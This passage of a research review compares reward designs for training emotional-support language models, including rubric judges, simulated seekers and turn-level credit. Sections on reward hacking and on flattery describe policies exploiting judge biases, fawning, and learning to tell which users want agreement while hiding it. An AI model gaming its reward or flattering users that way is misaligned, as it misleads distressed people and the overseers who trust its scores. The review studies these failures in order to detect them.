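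The smaller differences are hard to trust. When Huang and colleagues tested PERM with three random seeds on the same benchmark, its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge. The 0.4-point drop when expression was removed could easily be due to chance.

A faulty prompt may be another, simpler reason why expression seems to matter so little. The expression prompt printed in PERM's appendix inserts the policy's analysis where the reply should go. If Wang and colleagues trained with that prompt, the judge graded the style of the analysis, which no seeker would read. The printed prompt could be a copying mistake, since the judge reads the reply in the paper's equations.

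The ablation is better evidence for grading the policy's understanding of the seeker, which would follow from many theories of empathy, than for Barrett-Lennard's theory in particular. It doesn't compare the three steps of his cycle with three sensible criteria unrelated to his theory, or the harmonic mean with a plain average.

PERM also helps weaker models more. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.8 to 63.3, but Qwen3-4B, which started at 83.1, reached only 85.7. Training with a judge like GPT-4o-mini may not do much for a policy that is already good at emotional support.

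### Kardia-R1 and the emotion with a right answer

PERM relies on a judge to assess whether an analysis is plausible, whereas *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui et al., 2025) checks part of the policy's understanding against an answer key.

The researchers collected 671 public profiles from a personality forum and had GPT-4o play each person in situations from EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-4o also wrote the supporter's replies and graded them, revising a failed reply up to five times. This produced 22,080 conversations. The policy first learns to imitate the easier conversations, then trains on the harder ones with GRPO, writing eight candidates at each point. Every candidate has four labeled parts: a summary of what the seeker means, reasoning, the name of one emotion, and the reply.

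reward = (format + emotion + rubric) / 3

The format score depends on whether all four parts are present. The emotion score is 1 if the policy names the emotion recorded for the conversation, and 0 otherwise. For the rubric score, Qwen3-8B grades the reply on relevance, fluency, empathy, safety and consistency with the persona, and the total is scaled to between 0 and 1.

The emotion label strongly affects the total score in this formula. A well-formatted candidate with an excellent reply (0.9 on the rubric) and the wrong label gets 0.63, while one with a poor reply (0.3) and the right label gets 0.77. Some of the 32 labels overlap, which makes this weighting less reasonable. In one published example, a woman has turned down the advances of her friend's boyfriend. The table lists her emotion as "caring", which is GPT-4o's answer. Kardia-R1 answers "faithful", and Yuan and colleagues praise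 it for that. The table may contain a misprint, but both words describe her well, and only one would earn credit for the label.

Most of Kardia-R1's improvement came from fine-tuning, before this reward was used. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, GPT-5-mini rated its empathy at 2.59 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 3.74 after fine-tuning, and 3.79 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved consistency with the persona more, from 4.39 to 4.64.

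Yuan and colleagues also tried a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in the second stage. The empathy rating fell to 3.10, and the share of correct emotion labels fell from 66 to 45 percent. With Gemma-2B, however, the two rewards led to almost the same empathy rating, 3.66 for Skywork and 3.68 for Kardia-R1. The drop in label accuracy suggests that the Skywork version no longer rewarded correct labels. If so, the comparison changed two things at once. Kardia-R1 is a weak test of psychological theory because only one of its five rubric criteria is about empathy, and the other four would suit almost any assistant with a persona.

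### CARE and a new rubric for every turn

PERM and Kardia-R1 grade every reply by the same criteria. But someone whose father has just died may want comfort at first, then help making sense of a quarrel with a brother, and later advice about the funeral. A rubric suited to comforting replies would score the funeral advice inaccurately.

Huang and colleagues introduced Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE) in September 2026. Before each reply, a second language model, the rubric generator, reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric for that reply. The rubric always has three dimensions, adapted from the division of empathy into cognitive, affective and motivational parts. Cognitive empathy here includes helping the seeker reframe the situation. The motivational part becomes "proactive empathy", which means strengthening the seeker's ability to act on the problem.

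The generator decides how much weight each dimension gets and writes two to four criteria for it, with a description of every grade from 0 to 5. The example rubrics it learned from average about 970 words, which is far longer than the replies they grade. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scores each candidate reply:

reward = sum over the three dimensions of (weight × average score on that dimension's criteria)

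In one of the paper's cases, a seeker is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The generator gives proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and affective 0.25. The reply scores 4 and 3 out of 5 on the proactive criteria, 4 and 3 on the cognitive ones, and 3 and 2 on the affective ones. Dividing these scores by 5 and averaging them within each type gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The reward is the weighted sum of these averages, 0.65.

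The weights matter because GRPO compares replies with one another, and weighting can change which reply ranks higher. Equal weights would have given the first reply a similar score, 0.63. Suppose a second reply is kinder but less helpful with the pipe, scoring 0.5 on proactive, 0.6 on cognitive and 0.9 on affective empathy. With equal weights it would score 0.67 and rank above the first reply, but the generator's weights lower its score to 0.63 and put it below.

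This formula lets good scores make up for a bad one, as PsyCoPref's average does but PERM's harmonic mean does not. That suits the pipe example, where a little coldness is forgivable. It would be riskier with a bereaved seeker, for whom CARE depends on the generator to give affective empathy enough weight.

### What human preferences taught the generator

The generator first learned from 1,500 example rubrics, based on conversations from ESConv and a collection by Zhan and colleagues. Each supporter message had labels for its tactics. Huang and colleagues sorted these tactics into the three dimensions, counting questions and paraphrases as cognitive empathy, validation and self-disclosure as affective, and advice and information as proactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote a rubric to match what the supporter had done, and two other models checked it. The generator therefore began by learning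 what supporters tend to do at each point in a conversation, and the supporters in ESConv were crowdworkers.

The second stage used 2,800 preference pairs, with human annotators choosing the better of two model-written replies. The generator writes its rubric without seeing either reply. An LLM judge scores both replies by that rubric, and the generator earns more if the preferred reply comes out ahead:

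preference reward = sum over the dimensions of (weight × average of tanh((preferred score − rejected score) / 0.7))

The tanh function flattens large differences. A lead of one point on a criterion counts as 0.89 and a lead of three points as almost 1, so the generator gains little reward by writing criteria that exaggerate the gap. The generator also receives a small bonus for giving the most weight to the dimension that the preferred reply's tactics mostly served.

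Huang and colleagues tested the rubrics on 166 pairs that the generator hadn't seen.

| Rubric generator | Preferred reply scores higher | Tie | Rejected reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.3% | 13.8% | 36.8% |
| After the example rubrics | 47.6% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| After preference training | 59.4% | 11.5% | 29.1% |

Preference training mostly turned ties into correct verdicts and barely changed the share of wrong ones. Having fewer ties helps because GRPO gets no training signal from replies with equal scores. However, the finished rubrics still rank nearly three pairs in ten in the opposite order from the annotators.

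The effect on the policy was much larger. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and tested it on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The untrained model scored 9.14.

| Reward | Score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.41 | 72% |
| Equal weights, criteria written for each turn | 64.20 | 34% |
| Learned weights, fixed criteria | 41.62 | 1% |
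| Rubric generator before preference training | 28.21 | 11% |
| Scalar reward model from MICA | 22.92 | 1% |

The row with fixed criteria comes closest to using the theory alone. It applies the same two criteria for each kind of empathy in every turn, and it reaches less than half the full score even with the learned weights. The generator not yet trained on human preferences did even worse, although it was given the three dimensions and could write new criteria for every turn. Evidently, changing the criteria from turn to turn does not help if they measure the wrong things.

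The dimensions came from the theory, and the generator learned from human preferences when each one matters and what to look for within it. Learning what to look for seems to have mattered more, since replacing the learned criteria lowered performance by 50 points, compared with 27 for replacing the learned weights. CARE combines two approaches that people usually present as rivals, so its results can't be credited to psychology alone.

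MICA, another training method for long support conversations, has a reward model that outputs a single number. The 22.92 in the bottom row of the table shows that this reward model works badly when moved into a different training setup. It doesn't show that single-number rewards are hopeless, because MICA's complete method, which also works out how much credit each turn deserves, scored 78.98 in the same test. The judge comes from the same company as the model that scored replies during training. That could inflate the scores of all four versions that use rubrics, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between them much. CARE's lead over earlier methods also appeared with judges from Google and OpenAI and with human raters.

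The weights learned in preference training resemble the counselling advice to acknowledge feelings before trying to reinterpret them. Before this training, the generator gave cognitive empathy the most weight at every stage of a conversation, whatever the seeker felt. Afterwards, affective empathy got the most weight in the early turns, then declined, and cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. The generator also gave affective empathy more weight when the seeker expressed negative emotions. The weight on proactive empathy stayed small, so Hill's final stage, action, hardly shows up in the averages.

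The generator may have shifted toward affective empathy because it learned that seekers need it early in a conversation, or only because it learned that annotators like comfort. The annotators were outsiders, and ordinary preference labels favor emotional validation. The training conversations also lasted only eight turns. If Huang and colleagues count turns the same way for the conversations and the rubrics, the policy spent nearly all its training under rubrics that, on average, put affective empathy first.

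### Gaming a theory

The obvious objection is that a policy can game a theory-based score like any other. It never deals with the theory itself, only with a judge's reading of it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In these terms, reward hacking is training that increases the bias. With GRPO, this requires the bias to favor some replies in a group over others. For example, if the judge overrates affectionate closing lines, replies with one will score higher than replies without, and training will make these lines more common until every reply has one.

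The best measurements come from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on checklists, using one model to judge which items each answer satisfied. Three stronger models then checked the items newly credited to the policy. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three rejected 39 percent of the newly credited medical items early in training and 65 percent later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

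GPT-4o-mini is also PERM's judge. There it gives each step an overall grade instead of ticking off items, so the percentages don't carry over, but the types of error might. On the checklist task, in about a third of the cases, it accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, and in another third it gave credit for something the answer hadn't said. PERM's rubrics leave plenty of room for both errors. For instance, a reply can get a 4 for reception only if it identifies a hidden need and offers a specific, constructive perspective on it.

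A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a policy was trained with the stronger judge, models using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models judging without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Wang and colleagues anticipated this and added the bystander grade to address it. Their ablation shows that the grade was needed. When they removed it but kept all three grades from the empathy cycle, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 while the overall score fell by 1.7 points, and they describe the resulting replies as fawning. A plain check on quality therefore at least partly prevented fawning that the theory-based grades alone did not. The exact weight of the bystander grade seems unimportant, as weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave overall scores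 of 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4.

The check didn't get rid of templates, though. PERM's full reply to Emily's 12-word message is more than 150 words long. After "bittersweet", it suggests a candle, a book or some music, calls such moments "building blocks for your well-being", assures her that she deserves this peace and ends with two questions. Nearly all of that would suit any tired parent. The reply also paraphrases, validates, advises and encourages in much the same order as the models that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied.

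Another defense is to change the criteria so that no single trick keeps working. CARE changes them at every turn, and *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes them for every user. Its method, PereGRM, keeps PERM's three steps, harmonic mean and bystander penalty, but the judge first writes its own criteria from the user's history and personality. The judge can do this eight times and average the scores, which makes an odd set of criteria less harmful.

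Several rewards were tested on new users, with replies scored by the judge used in training and by one not used in training. Each score is an average over the three steps of the cycle, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Training judge (Qwen3) | Unfamiliar judge (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.73 | 2.86 |
| PERM | 4.24 | 3.11 |
| RLPA, which rewards fit with the user's preferences | 4.41 | 3.43 |
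| PereGRM | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| PereGRM, averaging eight sets of criteria | 4.53 | 3.58 |

PERM's gain halves with the unfamiliar judge, from 0.51 to 0.25, as expected if part of it came from optimizing for the training judge. PereGRM with eight sets of criteria keeps most of its gain (0.80 and 0.72), perhaps because its criteria are adaptable. RLPA, a personalization method not based on a theory of empathy, also keeps most of its gain and beats PERM under both judges. Personalization may therefore have helped more than the theory did, at least on this test, whose scoring criteria were also personalized.

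None of these defenses detects when gaming has begun. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a direct check in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts. A widening gap between their scores is a warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. The stronger judges' scores rose as long as that likelihood did, and when it leveled off, training had stopped helping. PERM's published training curves show only its own judges' scores, so readers can't tell from them whether the policy was still becoming more empathetic at the end or only getting better at earning high scores from GPT-4o-mini.

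## The case for scoring the effect on the person seeking support

Some researchers would rather reward a reply for having helped the person seeking support than for following counselling standards or theories of empathy, which describe what ought to help. They argue that if the person feels or copes better after a conversation, the wording doesn't need to satisfy an expert or fit a theory.

*Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model could earn perfect marks from a rubric by repeating "I'm sorry to hear that. That must be really hard" while the seeker loses interest, and calls this "hallucinated empathy". A well-written rubric would catch that reply, and PERM's rubric already marks down stock phrases. But people differ in what helps them, and nobody can write a rubric in advance that covers everyone.

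During training, a policy writes thousands of trial replies, many of them bad, and developers could not ethically test them on people in distress. A language model therefore plays the seeker. PERM's reception grade also stands in for the seeker's reaction, but its judge only estimates how the seeker would respond to a single reply, while a simulated seeker responds and continues the conversation.

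### Predicting the seeker's final rating

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this approach. Its reward was the drop in distress that seekers in ESConv reported over each conversation. To get more conversations, Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to find places in the finished ones where the supporter could have done better and to write a better line. Another model generated a possible continuation from there. A language model then predicted the new conversation's rating, using a few real conversations and their ratings as examples. The policy learned from the real and rewritten conversations, without talking to anyone during training.

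Off-the-shelf language models played the seeker poorly. Their characters were "overly agreeable", so the rewritten conversations ended too well. Hong and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a seeker model on real conversations, and trained a harder version on the quarter of those conversations that had gone worst.

Fifteen people then talked to the finished policy and the other models. Their distress fell by 1.7 points on a 5-point scale with the policy, by 1.4 with a model that imitated the best of the same conversations, and by 1.1 or 1.2 with the rest. They also found the policy more helpful than any other model, though no more comforting than the best of them. It is good that the test used real people, but they had picked a problem such as depression from the dataset and discussed it in every conversation, so their distress was probably at least partly acted. Ratings also varied so much between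 conversations that the 0.3-point lead could be due to chance.

### How the Sentient Agent works

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* replaces the single prediction at the end with a score that changes after every reply. Before each conversation, Zhang and colleagues have a language model write a persona for the simulated seeker from three character traits, three things the person might say to friends, and an age. The model then writes the event that led to the conversation, the person's stated goal, and rules for how the character's emotions would respond to different kinds of reply. Each character also has an intention hidden from the supporter.

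| What the seeker secretly wants | Scenarios out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Advice that solves the problem | 15 |
| Help reflecting on the incident and growing from it | 13 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 13 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 13 |
| A balanced analysis of the problem | 12 |
| An attentive listener while they pour out their feelings | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 11 |
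| Agreement that they were not at fault | 11 |

After each reply, the model playing the seeker answers a fixed series of questions about how its character would react, given the persona, the conversation so far and the hidden intention. It writes out the character's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then answers another series of questions to produce the seeker's next message.

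Suppose a simulated Emily has a score of 50 and secretly wants somebody to listen. A list of relaxation tips might lower the score to 40, and she would answer curtly. The supporter would see the curt answer but not the score or the reason. A question about her day might raise the score to 60 and draw out what is bothering her. This setup therefore gives questions fairer credit than ordinary preference labels do, because the policy can benefit later from what it learns.

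The rules written in advance amount to a rubric for each simulated person, though. Emily dislikes tips because a language model predicted beforehand that such a character would. Having a separate rubric for each person is better than using one for everyone, but the rubrics still depend on how a language model represents people.

### RLVER turns the emotion score into a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used the Sentient Agent for training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, talks to simulated seekers in 500 scenarios, for up to ten turns each. The reward for the whole conversation is

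reward = final emotion score / 100

Wang and colleagues tried GRPO and PPO, an older method that also trains a network to predict future reward. With each method, they trained one policy that had to write out its reasoning before every reply and one that replied directly. The reasoning policy got no reward if it left the reasoning out.

In the table, a success is a conversation that ends at the top of the emotion scale, and a failure is one that ends below 10. The last column gives scores for everyday chat, which was not part of the training.

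| Policy | Score | Successes | Failures | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best policy scored about the same as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 79.9 and was probably many times larger. Its other abilities declined little, with its score on a mathematics test falling from 77.8 to 76.6. But DeepSeek-V3 played the seeker in both training and testing, so the policy was tested on new characters played by the same model it had trained with.

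Reasoning before replying added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. An LLM judge found the PPO policy that reasoned better at recognizing deep emotions and unmet needs, and the one that replied directly better at suggesting solutions. Wang and colleagues report that policies without reasoning tended to settle on safe replies such as "I'm here for you". The reasoning may well have helped, but the prompts also differed. The prompt for direct replies described good replies as brief and colloquial, which left less room to be specific, and the printed prompt for reasoning policies has no such line.

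### Whether the reward is verifiable

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the simulated seeker follows explicit steps to derive every change in emotion from its persona, its goals and the conversation. They hope this will prevent the reward hacking that occurs with opaque reward models. Anyone can read the seeker's inner thoughts and rerun the conversation with the same model and settings.

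This makes the score reproducible, but it still depends on which model plays the seeker, unlike the mark for a mathematics answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten supporters with different simulated seekers, the average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In Huang and colleagues' re-test, the untrained Qwen model scored from 8 to 32, depending on the judge.

A simulated seeker that is equally generous to every reply does no harm, and different seekers did rank the supporters similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. However, spot checks found that the seeker played by GPT-4o was generous to surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" A policy trained on that seeker would learn to give such reassurance, and checking that the scores are reproducible would not reveal the problem.

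### EMPA scores the whole conversation

The final emotion score doesn't show how the conversation led to that result. EMPA also measures what happens during the conversation. Its judge first rates how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the seeker needs, then records progress or setbacks on each need after every reply.

Zhang and colleagues treat the needs as coordinates in space, with all needs met at the origin. Suppose a seeker needs 6 points of affective empathy, 2 of cognitive and 3 of proactive. The distance to the origin is √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. A reply earns credit for moving the seeker in the direction of the origin:

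credit = sum over the three needs of (progress × remaining need) / distance

A reply that makes 2 points of affective progress scores 2 × 6 / 7, or 1.7. Advice that makes 2 points of proactive progress scores only 0.9 because the seeker needs it less. An analysis that gains 2 cognitive points but makes the seeker feel 1 point less accepted scores −0.3. The formula therefore penalizes an otherwise strong reply that makes the seeker feel less accepted, which a simple rating of empathy might not do.

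A conversation succeeds only if its total credit passes a threshold. In addition, either the seeker's needs must be nearly met, or the supporter must have kept working in the right direction even though the seeker hardly changed. The second option seems fair, because nobody resolves a deep trauma in one chat.

For a finer comparison, EMPA combines three scores:

total = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.4 × stability

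Outcome covers how much of the original need is gone and how much useful work the supporter did. Efficiency covers progress per turn and detours. Stability covers how consistently the replies matched the seeker's needs, with penalties for harmful or showy ones. Averaging the published measures within each group gives these figures for four of the models tested:

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Total |
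|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113.0 | 121.4 | 94.3 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104.1 | 103.5 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104.1 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.7 | 28.3 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Seekers made as much progress with Seed as with Gemini, but they took much longer, which a score based only on the outcome would not show. Zhang and colleagues describe models like Seed as stuck in validation, repeatedly soothing the seeker without moving on.

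The bottom row shows a flaw in the efficiency score. Qwen 3 8B did no useful work, yet it scored 85 for avoiding detours, higher than Seed's 71, presumably because a conversation can be direct without making progress. This measure accounts for nearly half of Qwen's total.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether EMPA's score depends on the person or only on the words. They took 251 replies that had suited the seeker and reversed what the seeker needed, without changing the replies. The score fell in 72.5 percent of cases, compared with 29.1 percent for an LLM judge without a rubric. EMPA is more sensitive to the person, but its median drop was only 0.17, from an average starting credit of 2.61, so in many cases it gave nearly the same credit to a reply that no longer suited the seeker.

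### MICA and credit for single turns

A ten-turn conversation may end badly because of the fourth reply alone, but GRPO with one score per conversation would make all ten replies less likely. Comparing several versions of the fourth reply would be better, but the sampled conversations have diverged by then, so their fourth replies answer different messages. Continuing the conversation from every alternative reply would soon become impossible, since four replies at each of 15 turns would produce more than a billion conversations.

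Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, use EMPA's distances to get around this:

reward for a turn = distance before the reply − distance after it

The reward measures the change in distance because the distance itself mostly reflects earlier turns. Otherwise, a poor reply late in a good conversation would score better than an excellent reply to somebody still in despair.

Some replies help only later, so MICA also adds up the rewards from each turn onward, counting each successive turn 5 percent less than the one before. Suppose a painful but necessary question sets the seeker back 0.5 points, and the next two turns bring gains of 2 and 1. The question's long-run value is −0.5 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or about 2.3. A soothing reply that gains 0.5 points, with no later gains, has a long-run value of 0.5. MICA compares each turn's immediate reward with those of all other turns in a group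 of four conversations, and its long-run value with those of the same turn in the other conversations. It then averages the two results.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO raised its EMPA score from 15.7 to 28.2, while training it with MICA raised the score to 58.2. A simpler method that also scored single turns but ignored later gains reached 50.3. So for this model, most of MICA's lead over GRPO came from scoring each turn, and accounting for later gains added about 8 points. The MICA-trained model still passed only about 9 of EMPA's 30 scenarios.

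The improvement hardly carried over to EQ-Bench, a test outside EMPA, where the same policy went from 54.5 to 55.8. MICA's results held up when Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge used in training, with EMPA scores differing by at most 2.7 points across three judges. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of judge, but all three judges applied EMPA's criteria to conversations with the same simulated seeker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MICA needs feedback on every turn, which is hard to get outside a simulation.

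### Adding written feedback to the number

A reply that offers advice too early and one that dismisses the seeker's feelings could both get a low score of 2, so the score alone doesn't identify what went wrong. Ye and colleagues' method, Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), therefore also gives the policy a written explanation.

GPT-4o first selects the turns in ESConv that changed how the seeker's emotions developed, so that training doesn't focus on generic expressions of sympathy. At each of these turns, the policy generates several replies, and a simulated seeker reacts to each. A reward model compares all the replies and reactions together, ranks them and writes a critique of each. GRPO then uses the ranks as rewards.

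The critique of the worst reply also gives the policy guidance on every word, which a single reward does not. The policy processes that reply again with the critique and the seeker's reaction in its input, which changes the probability it assigns to each next word. Training then moves the policy toward those new probabilities when the critique is not in its input.

The gains were small on EmoHarbor, a test with simulated users that is scored from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.27, and its score for improving the user's mood rose only from 1.21 to 1.26. Ye and colleagues report a 12.4 percent improvement over GRPO, but GRPO had made the model slightly worse than before training. The overall score rose more on another test, ESC-Eval, from 1.27 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4.

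### Whether simulated seekers resemble people

A policy trained on simulated seekers may learn to help characters that are much easier to please than real people. Hong and colleagues' agreeable characters and GPT-4o's bias toward reassurance both raise this concern.

One response is to make the seekers tougher. Half of EMPA's scenarios have defensive characters who resist stock comfort. Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding and reserved seeker, which accepted 33 percent of the supporter's strategies, compared with 52 percent for the easier seeker. But policies trained on the tougher seeker did worse. The policy that reasoned before replying scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 when trained on the easier seeker. Even on a test with the tougher seeker, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 when trained on the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved seeker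 gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, developers have a practical reason to train on seekers who are unrealistically forthcoming.

Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the Sentient Agent is realistic. The first is that its final emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship, written by the psychologist behind the empathy cycle. But this mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself, because it filled in the questionnaire based on inner thoughts it had written while producing the emotion scores.

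The other evidence comes from four human annotators, who had the same information about the character as the simulator and judged whether the seeker's emotion should go up or down at 100 points in conversations. The simulator agreed with them 85 percent of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. So the simulator reacts much as people expect such a character to. But the annotators were not seekers themselves, and they judged only the direction of the change, while the reward depends on its size.

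Hong and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, though on a different task. Their agents asked for charity donations, and real and simulated people decided how much of $2 to give.

| Agent | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Trained on conversations invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Prompted to choose a strategy at each step | $0.51 | $0.40 |

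Hong and colleagues' agent beat the prompted agent with both simulated and real donors, but its lead was 45 cents with simulated donors and only 6 cents with real ones. The researchers point out that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or skeptical, which suited their agent. The test had only 15 real donors, and asking for money is different from comforting someone. Still, developers should probably expect gains with simulated seekers to shrink with real ones.

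### Feeling better and being helped

The seeker's mood could be the wrong thing to reward, even if it is measured accurately. Someone who is avoiding a difficult phone call might feel much better after a supporter agrees that it can wait. RLVER bases its reward on the seeker's mood at the end of a conversation of at most ten turns, so the supporter's reply would count as a success.

MICA partly addresses this by crediting replies for later progress. EMPA's proactive dimension also measures whether the seeker becomes more able to act. But the simulated seeker never has to make the phone call, and neither score covers what happens after the conversation ends.

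*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, by Tan, Xiong and colleagues, tests whether an improvement in the seeker's mood lasts when new upsetting events occur. Its benchmark has 328 emotional situations and 1,152 disturbing events. For example, a simulated seeker who regrets past choices might start to feel better, then go to a family gathering where relatives compare them with more successful peers. The supporter doesn't see the event and has to infer from the seeker's next message that something has happened. One score is the seeker's average emotional level over the conversation. Another measures how much more readily the seeker's mood rises than falls, with extra weight on recoveries from the lowest moods.

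This is a better test of durable support than a single final score, and it could plausibly serve as a reward. But its results are hard to reconcile with EMPA's. Qwen3-8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on average emotional level in English, 46.6 to 42.7. In EMPA, Qwen scored 12.2 and ranked last, while Gemini scored 90.7 and ranked fourth. The benchmarks measure different things, and Tan and colleagues also steer the models toward established strategies for regulating emotion, which may help a small model more. Even so, two developers who relied on different simulated seekers could reach opposite conclusions.

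### Learning to please

A policy rewarded for making people feel good may learn to flatter them, as happened when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to its reward. Some of the Sentient Agent's scenarios come close to rewarding flattery. Eleven of the 100 seekers want the supporter to agree that they were not at fault, but the scenarios establish only that they believe this. Gently raising the other person's side would lower the score.

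RLVER guards against flattery by using seekers who want different things. Flattery shouldn't satisfy a seeker who wants a balanced analysis, so a policy can't succeed with everyone by pleasing them all in the same way. This is a reasonable defense against a policy that treats all seekers alike, but it doesn't stop a policy from learning to identify the seekers who want agreement and giving it to them, which would make the policy better at pleasing people and its flattery harder to detect.

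The strategies RLVER's policies learned are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare, though some seekers mainly want advice. Agreeing with the seeker through self-disclosure also counts as deep empathy, as does telling a personal story, which a language model would have to invent.

EMPA has better protection because its judge evaluates evidence of progress rather than whether the seeker is pleased. But somebody has to define progress, which brings back the reliance on an expert or theorist that this approach was meant to avoid.

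### How much psychology these rewards contain

RLVER's reward has little psychological theory in it. The Sentient Agent's hidden intentions resemble ordinary wishes, and the Barrett-Lennard questionnaire is used only to check the scores afterwards. Ye and colleagues go further and reject expert criteria on principle. Their reward model still has to separate good reactions from bad, so its standard comes from whatever it learned about people in training.

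MICA is much more clearly psychology-grounded, because its reward comes from EMPA, whose three needs draw on Davis's work and later research on motivation. But Zhang and colleagues devised the geometry themselves. EMPA treats the needs as perpendicular, so progress on one leaves the others unchanged. Users' ratings in SENSE-7 suggest that seekers experience the needs together. If so, EMPA's distances rely on a separation between needs that people in distress may not make.

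## The case that general preference data is enough

Most of the evidence for psychology-grounded rewards comes from small models. PERM, RLVER, MICA and CARE all raised the scores of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which was poor at emotional support before training. A skeptic could argue that large general models already do what these methods teach. Many people comfort their friends well without knowing Barrett-Lennard's theory of empathy, and a model that has learned from enough conversations and preferences might do the same. Preference labels can also reward qualities that no theorist has named. On this view, theory helps models that are too weak to learn from ordinary preferences, and larger models will make it unnecessary.

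### How readers rate general models

In several studies, readers rated general models' comfort above that of trained people. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replied to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The 247 people who compared the replies rated GPT-4's compassion at 4.08 out of 5 and the volunteers' at 3.47. Readers who didn't know who had written the replies preferred GPT-4's 74 percent of the time (an effect size of 1.02 standard deviations), compared with 62 percent (0.47) among readers who did know.

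The volunteers were trained for telephone calls, where they can use their voice and ask what the caller means. Their written replies also did no better than those of untrained people whom the researchers had chosen for their compassionate writing. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 is better than the volunteers at writing a single kind message, which is a small part of a crisis responder's job.

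Results for relationship advice were similar, but the effects were smaller. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. GPT-4's advice scored higher for overall quality (effect size 0.41), for detecting the friend's emotional state (0.50) and for seeming motivated to engage with the friend (0.34). It had no advantage in seeming to share the friend's emotions. The researchers used only the advice that earlier readers had judged most human, so the sample doesn't represent GPT-4's usual writing.

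Professionals have given similar ratings. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven blinded raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, preferred a GPT-5.2 system's replies to the original therapists' on every dimension. But they compared only ten pairs, and one thing they judged was whether replies followed acceptance and commitment therapy. If the system's instructions described that therapy, some of its lead came from psychology. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found that chatbots seemed significantly more empathetic in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions were in dermatology and involved older models.

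*Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026) reports less favorable results. People rated nine models on 500 counselling conversations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even their replies showed "subtle failures in emotional resonance", meaning they could be accurate and safe without conveying warmth.

Most of these studies compare models with people, which is a larger problem for the skeptic. A model can write better comforting messages than a volunteer and still benefit from a psychology-grounded reward. High ratings also don't rule out the templated replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues found.

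### People and models in the same conversations

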